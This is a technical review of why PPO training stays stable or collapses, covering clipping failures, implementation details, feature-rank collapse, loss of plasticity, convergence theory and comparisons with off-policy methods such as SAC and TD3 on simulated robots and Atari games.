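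PQN has no limit on how far its policy can change. If two actions have estimated values of 1.00 and 1.01, a tiny update can switch the policy completely from one to the other. PQN still learns well, which is strong evidence that stable value learning doesn't need a clip. The case is different for a policy network trained for many steps on one batch. PPO failed without its clip, although that test used simulated robots and PQN's used discrete actions.

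The results don't show that fresh data alone made PQN stable. When Gallici and colleagues added a replay buffer of a million transitions, final performance was the same, though training took about six times as long. Removing layer normalisation or using one-step targets hurt performance substantially. PQN relies on its own estimates more than PPO does, since λ = 0.65 gives them a total weight of 0.97 in its targets. PPO's robot experiments in 2017 used small networks without layer normalisation, so normalisation appears to matter more when the targets contain a maximum and depend heavily on the network's own estimates.

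*Hadamax Encoding* (2025) bases a new network design on PQN and attributes PQN's stability to the combination of parallel data and normalisation. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) compares PQN directly with PPO. It notes that both collect data in the same way, and suggests that they behave differently mainly because of their loss functions.

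*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) added a term that keeps the network's internal features evenly spread. Across 57 Atari games, the term improved PQN on about 90% of games and PPO on 68%. The average gain over all of training was 889% for PQN and 25% for PPO. A few games with very low baseline scores could account for much of the 889%, but PQN also improved on a larger share of games. PQN therefore seems to have more instability left to remove than PPO, even though both train on fresh data.

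## Does clipping keep the policy close, and when does training still collapse?

In well-tuned runs on standard tasks, PPO usually keeps the new policy close to the old one on average, but the clip doesn't keep individual probability ratios inside the clip range. How far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and the features the network has learned. Training can still collapse when one of these goes wrong.

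### Two ways past the clip

The clip has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch, when every ratio is still 1. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that the size of this step depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the steepness of the surrogate objective.

The clip can also fail later because all samples share one network. A sample outside the clip range has zero gradient, but Tomar and colleagues note that the program averages gradients over the whole batch. The other samples still change the network, which also changes the clipped sample's ratio.

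In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) isolate this effect with a network whose last hidden layer has only one working unit. Suppose the unit outputs 1 in state x and 3 in state y, and the policy takes the first of two actions with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ × output)). At θ = 0, that probability is 0.5 in both states. The batch contains one sample of the first action from each state, both with an advantage of +1, so training raises θ.

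At θ = 0.135, the ratio in state y reaches 1.2 and the gradient from that state's sample becomes zero. The ratio in state x is only 1.07, so the gradient from its sample keeps raising θ until that ratio also reaches 1.2, at θ = 0.405. By then the ratio in state y is 1.54. If the unit's output in state y were −0.5 instead, the same increase in θ would make the good action less likely there, with a ratio of about 0.9.

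PPO training often moves a sample's probability in the wrong direction for its advantage. Karpel, Sabach and colleagues (2025), in *Directional-Clamp PPO*, measured probability ratios throughout PPO training on simulated robots. On average, 40% of the samples with positive advantages had become less likely, and 35% of those with negative advantages had become more likely. If a sample's advantage had no effect on its ratio, both shares would be about half.

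### Large ratios with a small average change

Engstrom and colleagues trained TRPO and PPO on Humanoid and recorded the largest ratio and the average KL divergence between successive policies. PPO's largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the limit of 1.2, while its average KL divergence stayed within 0.07, the limit they set for TRPO. Results were nearly the same on states and actions not used in training.

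These two results are compatible because the largest ratio in a batch can be far from 1 even when the policy changes little. If a normal distribution's mean moves by 0.37 standard deviations, the KL divergence is 0.07, and an action z standard deviations from the old mean, in the direction of the move, has a ratio of e^(0.37z − 0.07). In a batch of 2,048 samples, the most extreme z is usually about 3.4, so the largest ratio is above 3. Even at a KL divergence of 0.01, TRPO's original limit, the largest ratio would be about 1.6. A ratio outside the clip range therefore doesn't prove that the update was too large.

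An update can be large even when every sampled ratio is inside the clip range. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first action from this state. An update could leave the first probability unchanged, raise the second to nearly 0.5 and cut the third to one in a million. The sampled ratio is still 1, but the KL divergence is about 2.9. Yuhui Wang, Hao He and Xiaoyang Tan proved a general theorem to this effect in 2020. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restates it and adds that the theorem is about a single sample, while a large batch usually covers more of the actions.

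The ratios can also move far outside the clip range. Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, trained PPO on the four-legged Ant with a learning rate that fell to zero during training. The ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5 even with a clip range of 0.9 to 1.1, which gave the best returns. More epochs per batch spread the ratios further, with no sign of a limit.

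### How much the implementation details matter

PPO's standard implementation contains many features that the 2017 paper barely mentions or omits. Engstrom and colleagues list nine. For example, the implementation scales rewards by the spread of recent returns, normalises observations, starts from specially chosen weights, lowers the learning rate over time and clips the critic's estimates around their old values.

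They tested four of these extras in all 16 combinations on Humanoid and Walker2d, choosing the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, the choice of initial weights and lowering the learning rate during training each had a large effect, and the highest returns needed all three. They do not list the fourth, clipping the critic's estimates, among those that mattered.

They then compared PPO with TRPO, with and without the extras, training at least 80 agents for each average return in the table.

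| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without the extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with the extras but no clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On each task, adding the extras raised the return of at least one of the two algorithms by more than 400. Switching between PPO and TRPO with the extras held fixed never changed the return by more than 242. Much of PPO's reputation for outperforming TRPO therefore seems to come from these extras, which could improve either method. The comparison somewhat favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of extras but gave PPO the standard one.

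On Hopper and Humanoid, PPO without a clip did about as well as ordinary PPO, given the uncertainty in the averages. On Walker2d it scored 425 lower, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Engstrom and colleagues describe the overall difference as small, but the clip probably helped on Walker2d.

### Why removing the clip was a disaster in 2017 but not in 2020

In the 2017 comparison by Schulman and colleagues, PPO without a clip or penalty did worse on average than a random policy. Engstrom and colleagues got a different result in 2020, most likely because they tuned the learning rate separately for each version of PPO. The best rate without the clip was 5 to 7.5 times lower than with it.

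In the can-collecting example, the clip stopped the robot's probability of searching at about 0.6 after 11 steps, while 80 steps without the clip raised it to 0.89. With a step size seven times smaller, those 80 steps would also end near 0.6, because they would have about the same effect as 11 of the larger ones. A low learning rate can therefore provide much of the clip's limit on how far the policy moves.

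Other differences probably contributed. The 2020 version without a clip also used a tuned set of extras, including a cap on the gradient's length. Engstrom and colleagues didn't test HalfCheetah, the task where failure dominated the 2017 average.

The two results suggest that PPO needs some limit on how far its repeated steps move the policy, but the limit doesn't have to be the clip. In practice, the clip may help by allowing a higher learning rate, though neither experiment tested this directly.

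### Proposed repairs

Most repairs change the gradient where the clip gives too little control. Truly PPO, which Wang, He and Tan proposed in 2020, builds on a method called rollback. In the PPO-RB version, the objective slopes downward beyond the clip range instead of staying flat, so the gradient pushes the ratio back. Karpel and colleagues explain that Truly PPO itself applies rollback to the KL divergence and starts it when a KL-based condition is met.

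Xie and colleagues replace the clip with a smooth penalty. Their method, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), uses this objective for each sample:

r × A − |A| × (r − 1)² / (2ε)

This objective is highest at r = 1 + ε for a good action and at r = 1 − ε for a bad one. At any other ratio, the sample's gradient points towards that maximum.

Directional-Clamp PPO, from Karpel and colleagues, keeps the clip and strengthens the correction for samples whose ratio r has moved in the wrong direction. Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO), from Sun and colleagues, removes the clip. It takes ordinary gradient steps on the surrogate objective and stops using the batch when the average of |r − 1| passes a threshold.

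The table shows how strongly each objective pushes the ratio of a good action (A = +1) at three points, with ε = 0.2. A negative number means the gradient lowers the ratio. For illustration, the rollback has a slope of 0.3, and the directional clamp has a slope of 3 for ratios below 0.9.

| Objective | r = 0.7 | r = 1.1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's clip | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rollback (PPO-RB) | 1 | 1 | −0.3 |
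| SPO | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Directional clamp | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| No clip, early stopping (ESPO) | 1 | 1 | 1, until the program stops |

In the earlier example with states x and y, the ratio in state y reached 1.54 under PPO's clip. ESPO with a threshold of 0.25 would stop at about 1.37, because stopping also ends the updates from the state x sample. SPO would settle at about 1.24, where the pull back in state y balances the push from state x.

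#### Early stopping

Sun and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25 on all their tasks, which means the old and new policies differ in at least one decision in eight when they reach it. For ordinary PPO, they decreased the learning rate during training and used the clip range that worked best. They ran each method five times.

ESPO clearly beat PPO and TRPO on Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d and a humanoid stand-up task, where PPO mostly stopped improving after about a million steps while ESPO continued to improve. Adding a KL-based stopping rule to ordinary PPO also kept the ratios under control and helped a lot on Ant, HalfCheetah and both humanoid tasks. This is good evidence that deciding when to stop updating on a batch matters more than the shape of the clip.

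Collecting more data with ten parallel workers instead of one also greatly improved PPO on Ant and both humanoid tasks. On Ant, PPO with ten workers beat ESPO with one. Sun and colleagues suggest that large-scale training may explain PPO's success in complex games.

#### Simple Policy Optimization

Xie and colleagues compared PPO and SPO on six simulated robot tasks, using policy networks with three and seven layers and leaving the other settings unchanged. With three layers, PPO had the higher return on three tasks and SPO on the other three. With seven layers, PPO's return was between 13% and 65% of SPO's on all six tasks.

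The largest batch average of |r − 1| during each run ranged from 113 to 4,019 across the tasks for seven-layer PPO, but stayed below 0.2 for SPO. An average over all possible actions couldn't exceed 2, because each policy's probabilities sum to 1. Averages as large as PPO's therefore mean that some sampled actions became far more likely. The networks may have been memorising actions from the batch.

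These results show that PPO's clip can fail badly when the network is enlarged and nothing else changes. A lower learning rate might have prevented the failure, so the results don't show that PPO can't train deep networks. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem on Atari with an 18-layer image network, and lowering ε to 0.1 didn't keep PPO's ratios under control.

In a broader test with ten random seeds, SPO did best on nearly all the summary measures. The seven other methods tested included PPO with a KL penalty, PPO-RB and variants of Wang, He and Tan's KL-based condition.

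#### Directional-Clamp PPO and rollback

Karpel and colleagues compared four methods on seven robot tasks, with five seeds each. One of them, Leaky PPO, does the opposite of rollback and keeps a small gradient that pushes the ratio further beyond the clip range. The table shows average returns at the end of training.

| Task | PPO | PPO-RB | Leaky PPO | Directional-Clamp PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
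| HalfCheetah | 5,753 | 5,494 | 5,468 | 5,817 |
| Hopper | 938 | 1,006 | 526 | 1,297 |
| Swimmer | 257 | 289 | 296 | 324 |
| Ant | 5,814 | 5,970 | 5,973 | 5,763 |
| Reacher | −4.78 | −4.67 | −4.72 | −4.66 |
| Humanoid | 901 | 930 | 914 | 1,137 |
| Walker2d | 3,751 | 3,078 | 3,842 | 3,765 |

Rollback and Leaky PPO change the objective in opposite directions, yet each beat PPO on five of the seven tasks, mostly by small margins. This suggests that either the objective's shape just beyond the clip range matters little with these settings, or five seeds are too few to detect its effect.

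Directional-Clamp PPO did about 26% to 38% better than PPO on Hopper, Swimmer and Humanoid and about the same on the other tasks. Karpel and colleagues tuned its two extra settings on these tasks, while PPO-RB and Leaky PPO used the settings from their original papers, so the comparison favours the new method.

Karpel and colleagues' explanation for the gain is also incomplete. The clamp reduced the share of samples that had moved far in the wrong direction from about 6.5% to 4%. But the best settings slightly increased the share that had moved in the wrong direction by any amount, and settings that lowered this share gave worse returns. They suggest that some movement in the wrong direction may help exploration.

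### Failures that the usual benchmarks hide

Most tests of the repairs above use the same few simulated robots. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) instead presents three tiny problems on which standard PPO fails. Each problem involves only one decision, so the critic and the deadly triad play no real part in the failures.

In the first problem, the action is a number, and the reward has a peak near −0.9. Outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8, the reward is pure noise. PPO with a normally distributed policy quickly finds the peak and reduces the policy's standard deviation. After about ten batches, the policy drifts away from the peak and the reward falls.

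Training can still collapse because rare actions produce large gradients when the policy is narrow. For a normal distribution, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (a − mean) / variance. An action three standard deviations above the mean gives a slope of 3 if the standard deviation is 1, but 60 if it is 0.05. One noisy sample can therefore move a narrow policy out of the rewarding interval, and clipping doesn't bring it back. The next batch is then almost all noise, and the narrow policy is unlikely to find the interval again.

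The second problem has 100 separate actions. About half earn nothing, about half earn around 0.5, and one earns 1 on average. PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half the runs.

If a batch doesn't contain the best action, the mediocre ones look good, and the clipped objective rewards raising their probabilities by up to 20% per batch. If their probabilities total 0.49 at the start, four such increases would bring the total to 1. The best action then becomes less and less likely to appear in a batch. Lowering the learning rate a hundredfold still left 15% of runs stuck, while PPO with a KL penalty succeeded in all 20 runs. With 1,000 actions, the KL penalty succeeded in about 30% of runs and the clip in fewer than 10%.

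In the third problem, the reward has a lower peak at +1 and a higher one at −2. The policy starts as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It samples actions near +1 about 4.5 times as often as actions near −2, so the gradient leads it to the lower peak. The starting distribution causes this failure, and any method that starts from the same samples could fail the same way.

Hsu and colleagues explain why standard benchmarks don't reveal these problems. The robot tasks have sensible limits on the actions, and their rewards mostly change smoothly, with a single peak. Many implementations also use a standard deviation that doesn't depend on the state, which keeps it from shrinking too quickly. Atari games have few actions, at most 18.

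They recommend a KL penalty for the first two problems and a Beta distribution for the first and third. A Beta distribution covers a fixed interval, can start out nearly uniform and gives less weight to rare actions. It also doubled PPO's return on Humanoid after a million steps. With Beta distributions, the KL penalty matched or beat the clip on most of the standard robot tasks. But in Colletti and Holzinger's experiments, the penalties did much worse than the clip on Ant. Whether a penalty or the clip works better seems to depend on the form of the policy and on tuning.

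### Collapse after long training

PPO can also learn a task well and then lose the ability. Tomar and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO on Ant with the same implementation extras, and both reached a return of about 1,000 after a million steps. After 10 million steps, TRPO's return was 4,682 and PPO's had fallen to 59. TRPO was ahead on five of the six tasks, though each result is the average of only five runs.

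Performance doesn't always decline. Karpel and colleagues' PPO scored 5,814 on a later version of the Ant task, using settings that other practitioners had tuned. But a test that stops at a million steps can miss a collapse.

Moalla and colleagues studied such collapses on six Atari games and four robot tasks. They measured the rank of the policy network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer, from which the network computes its action probabilities. The feature rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary across states. If the features vary in only one direction, the network can place states only along a single line, however much the states differ.

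The feature rank eventually fell in five of the six games. It also fell in seven of eight cases on the robot tasks, which were run with two kinds of network unit. The inputs to the last hidden layer's units grew steadily larger before the rank fell.

Training for more epochs on each batch made both changes happen sooner. Off-policy methods degrade in a similar way when they take too many updates per environment step. With enough epochs, performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. The collapse also occurred with fewer epochs when Moalla and colleagues trained for long enough, so extra epochs speed it up but aren't necessary.

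The critic doesn't seem to cause the collapse. On the Atari game Phoenix, the critic's feature rank was still high when the policy failed, and in most environments it fell only after the policy's performance had declined. In the sparse-reward game Gravitar, however, the critic's rank collapsed first. The policy and critic were separate networks in these runs.

After a full collapse, nearly all the units in the policy's last hidden layer output zero in every state. The action probabilities then depend only on constants in the output layer, so they are the same in every state. The policy also acts almost at random, so checking for low average entropy, the usual warning sign of a collapsed policy, can miss the problem.

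### Why the clip fails when states look alike

PPO clips each sample separately, so it relies on an update for one state having little effect on most others. The effect is small if the network gives different states very different features. Suppose state x has features (1, 0) and state y has features (0, 1). An update to the output weights that raises an action's probability in x does not change the policy in y, so clipping the sample from y stops its ratio from changing.

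If only one feature still works, every update affects all states, as in the earlier example where the ratio in state y rose to 1.54. With thousands of samples, the effect can be much larger, because every sample still inside its clip range changes the same few weights, and this also changes the ratios of all the clipped samples.

Moalla and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. While the feature rank was high, it showed no clear relation to the size of the ratio violations. As the rank fell to single digits, the average of the ratios below 1 − ε dropped sharply. Poor features can then weaken the clip, allowing larger policy changes that damage the features further.

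Moalla and colleagues showed that the connection holds near the collapse, but they don't claim that it explains ratio violations earlier in training. They used small networks without normalisation layers and kept the learning rate constant, whereas the 2017 Atari settings gradually reduced both the learning rate and the clip range to zero. Their results suggest that long training with common network designs risks collapse, but the collapse rates may not apply to other set-ups.

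Moalla and colleagues' main remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), extends the idea of staying close to the old policy to the inside of the network. It penalises the squared change in the inputs to the hidden units since the batch was collected. PFO raised the feature rank, reduced the ratio violations and removed the collapses on the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame, although they didn't tune the size of the penalty. Because changing the features also improved the clip and the returns, the experiment is better evidence of a causal link than the correlations are.

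Sharing the hidden layers between the policy and the critic helped on Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, because training the critic kept the shared features from deteriorating. Sharing was harmful on Gravitar, where the policy's features collapsed along with the critic's. It also became harmful on Phoenix when Moalla and colleagues hid 90% of the rewards.

### Loss of plasticity

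A collapsed policy could in principle recover by training on new data, but the network may no longer be able to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. In several papers from 2021 to 2023, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that PPO agents gradually lose plasticity, and they traced part of the problem to the optimiser, Adam.

Moalla and colleagues tested plasticity by taking copies of the network from different points in training and training each for a fixed number of steps to imitate a randomly initialised network. Later copies imitated it less well, and the policy network's error rose sharply around the time of the collapse. The improvement in PPO's objective on each batch also shrank towards zero. Because the collapsed policy's actions were almost random, it kept receiving varied data, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain why it didn't recover.

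Part of the reason is that the task changes as the policy improves. The policy visits new states, and the advantages of its actions change, so the network has to keep fitting new targets with weights adapted to old ones. In addition, a unit that outputs zero for every state passes back no gradient, so it can't easily become active again.

Adam can make such changes more dangerous. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the first average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second roughly the last 1,000. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 0.01 and jumps to 1. After ten steps at 1, the first average is about 0.65, but the square root of the second is only about 0.1, so Adam's step is about 6.5 times its normal size. If both averages covered 10 steps, the step would be about 0.8 times its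 normal size.

Dohare and colleagues, among others, therefore recommend making the two averages equally short. Moalla and colleagues tried this and also tried resetting both averages for every new batch. On Atari, the two changes slowed the decline of the features and reduced ratio violations, but they didn't reliably prevent collapse and did poorly on Gravitar.

Other researchers reset parts of the network or add new units during training. Another option is to keep the features evenly spread, which helped PPO on most Atari games in the 2026 study of isotropic Gaussian representations.

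### What convergence theory has established by 2026

Theoretical results on PPO cover increasingly realistic versions of the algorithm, but each leaves out part of what can go wrong. Su and colleagues compare the results closest to PPO as it is used. In 2023, Jin, Li and Wang analysed PPO's actual clipped objective with several updates per batch. They proved that training approaches a point where the gradient of the return is small, up to an error from sampling and imperfect advantages, but they didn't analyse how the critic learns. The proofs by Huang and colleagues and by Döring and colleagues cover the modified versions of PPO described earlier.

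An October 2026 analysis by Su and colleagues shows that the gradient of the return and the critic's error both become small on average if the policy learns slowly enough relative to the critic. This condition matters because each network's errors affect the other's training.

With suitable step sizes, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/5), where T is the number of updates. Making it ten times smaller could take about 300 times as many updates and 3,000 times as many fresh runs of the task. These are worst-case rates, and practical training may be much faster.

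Su and colleagues assume that the policy stays close to the old one, rather than deriving this from the clip. Their proof requires the average KL divergence from the old policy to stay below a fixed limit at every update, and to reach the rate above, this limit must shrink as T grows. The clip enters the bound only as a source of error. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a run in which the clip fails and the policy moves far away.

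The natural way to enforce the assumption is to stop when the measured KL divergence becomes too large. Su and colleagues caution that this check isn't enough, because it measures the divergence on a finite sample, while the theorem assumes a limit on the true average. They also give a stopping rule with a guarantee.

A small gradient also doesn't mean that the policy is good. The can-collecting robot had a small gradient and a bad policy after an oversized update almost stopped it from searching. Su and colleagues assume that every relevant action has some minimum probability, but that assumption still allows this case. Part of their bound can grow with the square of 1 divided by that minimum. If the robot searches once in 22,000 decisions, that square is about 500 million, so the guarantee would be useless in practice.

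## On which tasks is PPO more stable than off-policy methods?

PPO is usually more stable when fresh data are easy to collect and nobody has adapted the off-policy method to the task. Both conditions usually held in robot simulation until about 2025. Since then, researchers have adapted SAC and TD3 to the same simulators, and the new versions match or beat PPO on many of the same robots. When data are scarce, SAC usually learns more than PPO, and its results also varied less in a study with 100 random seeds per task.

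### Four meanings of stability

Researchers may call a training method stable for any of these reasons:

- The return doesn't collapse after it has risen.
- Runs that differ only in their random seed give similar results.
- Changes to the learning rate and other settings make little difference.
- One set of settings works on many tasks.

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues defined a robust method as one that succeeds on a variety of problems without tuning. A method can be stable in one sense but not in others. For example, a method that fails in every run has a small spread across seeds but is not robust.

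Stability is separate from data efficiency, which is how few environment steps a method needs, and from wall-clock time, which is how many hours training takes. A method that needs 100 million steps can be very stable, and it can still finish training first if the simulator is fast.

### The Atari comparison of 2017

Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C, which is on-policy, and ACER, which learns from both new and replayed data. They ran each method three times on each of 49 Atari games and counted the games on which each method had the highest average reward.

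| Average reward | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

The first count favours fast learning and the second favours a high final score, so PPO tended to learn faster while ACER more often finished ahead. Neither count measures stability, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one and three runs per game give little information about how much results vary between runs. Schulman and colleagues also reported that PPO did worse than DQN for the same amount of data, though PPO needed much less computation.

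### Thousands of simulated robots

PPO became the standard method for training robots after graphics processors could simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, use a typical set-up, in which 8,192 copies of a legged robot each take 24 steps, or about half a second of walking. PPO makes 20 gradient steps on each batch of 196,608 transitions. After 800 rounds it has used 157 million transitions, or about 36 days of simulated time.

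This much data is easy to generate in a simulator, so PPO's poor data efficiency matters less. Huge batches also make its gradient estimates less noisy. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that PPO improved greatly on several tasks with ten parallel workers instead of one.

Software support probably explains part of PPO's dominance. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that PPO is often the only algorithm that the popular robot-learning frameworks support. Sabatini and colleagues' tasks also use reward functions designed for PPO. Unlike the 2017 version, the PPO in that set-up adapts its learning rate to keep the KL divergence of each update near 0.01, so its reliability on robots can't be attributed to the clip alone.

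### Off-policy methods catch up

*FastTD3* (2025) describes a version of TD3 with parallel simulation, large batches, carefully chosen settings and a critic with fixed bins. This version solved humanoid tasks on which earlier methods took tens of hours or failed. Seo and colleagues then used FastTD3 and an improved FastSAC to train two full-body humanoid robots to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics card. PPO learned much more slowly and struggled when the simulator pushed the robots every one to three seconds. FastSAC policies also worked on a real humanoid, which followed a dance more than two minutes long.

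*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested another version of SAC on 25 tasks in fast simulators. PPO trained for 200 million steps and the off-policy methods for 50 million. FlashSAC was about level with PPO on the 15 tasks with simpler robots, such as grippers and four-legged walkers, and did much better on the 10 tasks with humanoids or many-fingered hands. FlashSAC used the same settings on every task except for the discount factor, while the other methods had settings tuned for each task. Even with this tuning, FastTD3 often failed, for example on a four-legged walking task and on pulling a cube with a gripper.

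These off-policy methods don't reuse their data much more than PPO does. The table shows what the published settings imply.

| | PPO (Sabatini and colleagues) | SAC (Sabatini and colleagues) | FlashSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New transitions per round | 196,608 | 196,608 | 1,024 |
| Gradient steps per round | 20 | 200 | 2 |
| Average uses of each transition | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Age of the oldest data, in gradient steps | 20 | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |

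Parallel simulation fills the buffer so quickly that the replayed data are far fewer policy updates old than DQN's were, which probably makes off-policy learning easier. The data are still more varied than PPO's, and Kim and colleagues consider this a main advantage of off-policy methods on complex robots. They found that enlarging the buffer to 10 million transitions made training more stable, while enlarging it to 50 million slowed training down.

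Fast off-policy methods can still lose what they have learned, as FastSAC did in tests by Lu and colleagues. FastTD3 improved more steadily, while PPO learned slowly and levelled off at much lower returns on all four humanoid walking tasks. PPO was stable in that it didn't collapse, but a user would still prefer either of the other methods.

### Why SAC failed on PPO's robot tasks

Sabatini and colleagues traced SAC's failures in parallel simulation to three causes.

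The first is the range of the actions. SAC usually stretches its policy to fill whatever range the simulator declares. If a joint's useful commands lie between −1 and 1 but the declared range is −100 to 100, SAC draws a number x from a normal distribution and outputs 100 × tanh(x). With a standard deviation of 1, fewer than 1% of its early actions are useful. PPO typically samples actions directly from a normal distribution, so with the same standard deviation, 68% of its early actions are useful. Instead of using the declared range, Sabatini and colleagues calculate the range from each joint's physical limits and start with a standard deviation of 0.15.

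The second cause is the time limit, after which simulators restart a robot even if it is walking well. If the robot earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.97, its state is worth about 33. A program that treats the restart as a fall sets the target for the last step to 1 instead of about 33. PPO can correct this by adding the critic's current estimate, because it discards the data soon afterwards. SAC may sample the same transition thousands of updates later, when that estimate is out of date, so it has to store the state just before the restart and recompute its value each time.

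The third cause is that one-step targets pass information back too slowly. On rough ground, one bad step can end a run, but the critic learns about the failure one state at a time. To speed this up, Sabatini and colleagues add up five real rewards before bootstrapping.

With these changes, SAC matched PPO on five four-legged robots and beat it on two humanoids, using PPO's reward functions. Both methods used one set of settings for the four-legged robots and a different entropy setting for the humanoids.

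Of the three causes, only the slow spread of rewards relates directly to the deadly triad, because the longer targets that spread rewards faster also rely less on bootstrapping. A wrong action range would also hurt an on-policy method that scaled its actions the same way. The time-limit error is a bookkeeping mistake that replay makes harder to avoid. Some of the problems people blame on off-policy learning therefore came from simulators and conventions that suited PPO.

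Value learning was still part of the problem. Seo and colleagues found that an earlier version of FastSAC was unstable on humanoids. Their improved version uses layer normalisation, averages its two critics instead of taking the lower estimate, and explores less. With all these changes, training was also stable with unlimited action ranges, which suggests that a bad action range does the most harm when the rest of the method is already unstable. Kim and colleagues started from an ordinary critic and added components that bound its weights, features and gradients. Training became steadier and returns rose as they added them, so the simulator's conventions were probably not the only problem.

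### Sensitivity to settings

Many settings can matter for FastSAC. A widely used implementation of SAC lets the standard deviation of its actions, before they are squashed into range, rise to about 7.4. Seo and colleagues cap it at 1 because the higher limit sometimes caused instability when the entropy bonus also started out large. They also use different discount factors and targets for the policy's randomness for walking than for copying human motion. For FastTD3, the smallest exploration noise they tried worked best.

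FlashSAC seems less sensitive. Kim and colleagues expressed the target for the policy's randomness as a standard deviation, so that one value suits robots with different numbers of joints. Values from 0.05 to 0.25 all led to similar final scores, but testing one setting on four tasks doesn't show that the whole method is insensitive.

PPO's reputation for needing little tuning comes mostly from practical experience. Researchers have already spent years tuning its settings for robots, and Engstrom and colleagues showed that the learning rate and implementation extras strongly affect PPO. A fair test would give every method the same number of trial settings on each task, but few studies do this because it takes a lot of compute.

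### Spread across random seeds

The best evidence on random seeds comes from Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They ran each method 100 times on each task, with a single copy of the environment. They averaged the return over each run, then measured the gap between the 95th and 5th percentiles of these averages as a percentage of the possible score range. On a task with scores from 0 to 1,000, a gap of 30 means that the 95th-percentile run scores 300 points more than the 5th-percentile run.

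The table compares four methods on simulated control tasks. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 are off-policy methods that also learn to predict what the environment will do. The gap is an average over the 21 tasks where all four methods could learn something, and the other columns are averages over 48 tasks.

| Method | Steps per run | Gap between lucky and unlucky runs | Median score | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
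| PPO | 10 million | 29.3 | 28.9 | 20.6 |
| SAC | 1 million | 19.9 | 26.4 | 22.2 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12.0 | 39.8 | 33.7 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18.2 | 40.7 | 32.6 |

PPO varied the most, even though it had ten times as much data as SAC. On a task where the robot only has to stand, PPO's scores ranged from about 200 to 900. On a pendulum task, about 30% of its runs failed. The variation partly reflects differences in how quickly runs learned, but PPO also varied more than SAC over the last 100,000 steps (33 against 25).

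Normalising the networks narrowed PPO's gap but left SAC's mostly unchanged, so PPO's gap depends partly on its network design. For discrete actions, DQN and its successor Rainbow had similar gaps of 17 and 14 on five Atari games.

Sabatini and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with SAC varying more than PPO across seeds. The number of parallel copies of the environment may explain the difference. Episodes in Tanaka and Mahmood's tasks last up to 1,000 steps, so a PPO batch of 2,048 steps from one copy would contain only about two full episodes, and two unrepresentative episodes could push the policy in the wrong direction. With 8,192 copies, random variation averages out within each batch.

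SAC's results also varied more than PPO's in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a study of simulated ships. A version of PPO with memory had a higher average reward, but SAC's best results were often higher than PPO's.

### Comparisons that disagree

Three other comparisons reach different conclusions about PPO and SAC. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (*PPO vs. SAC*, 2026) trained two robot arms to reach for targets together. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, 2026) trained simulated fighter aircraft. Gao, Ju and colleagues (*Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, 2026) used 12 standard control tasks.

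| Study | Seeds | Steps | What it says about stability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and Mahmood | 100 | 10 million for PPO, 1 million for SAC | Spread across seeds | SAC varies less |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 | 1 to 3 million | Success on many tasks with PPO's settings fixed | SAC scores highest, then TD3; PPO is lower |
| Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu | 5 | 4 million | Spread across seeds; response to a few changes in settings | SAC succeeds, PPO fails in every run |
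| Dantas and colleagues | 5 | 500,000 | Collapse within a run, with near-default settings | PPO is best, TD3 rises and then declines |
| Lu and colleagues | 3 | Same for all methods | Collapse within a run | FastSAC declines on some tasks, PPO stays low |

#### The two robot arms

In Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu's October 2026 comparison of SAC and PPO, each robot arm has to bring its gripper to within a centimetre of a target at roughly the right angle. It receives a small reward at each step for being close and a bonus of 300 for finishing. SAC finished the task in 78.6% of test episodes, with its five runs ranging from 69% to 85%. PPO finished it in 7.4%, with its five runs ranging from 1% to 14%. PPO's success rate varied no more across seeds than SAC's, because PPO failed consistently.

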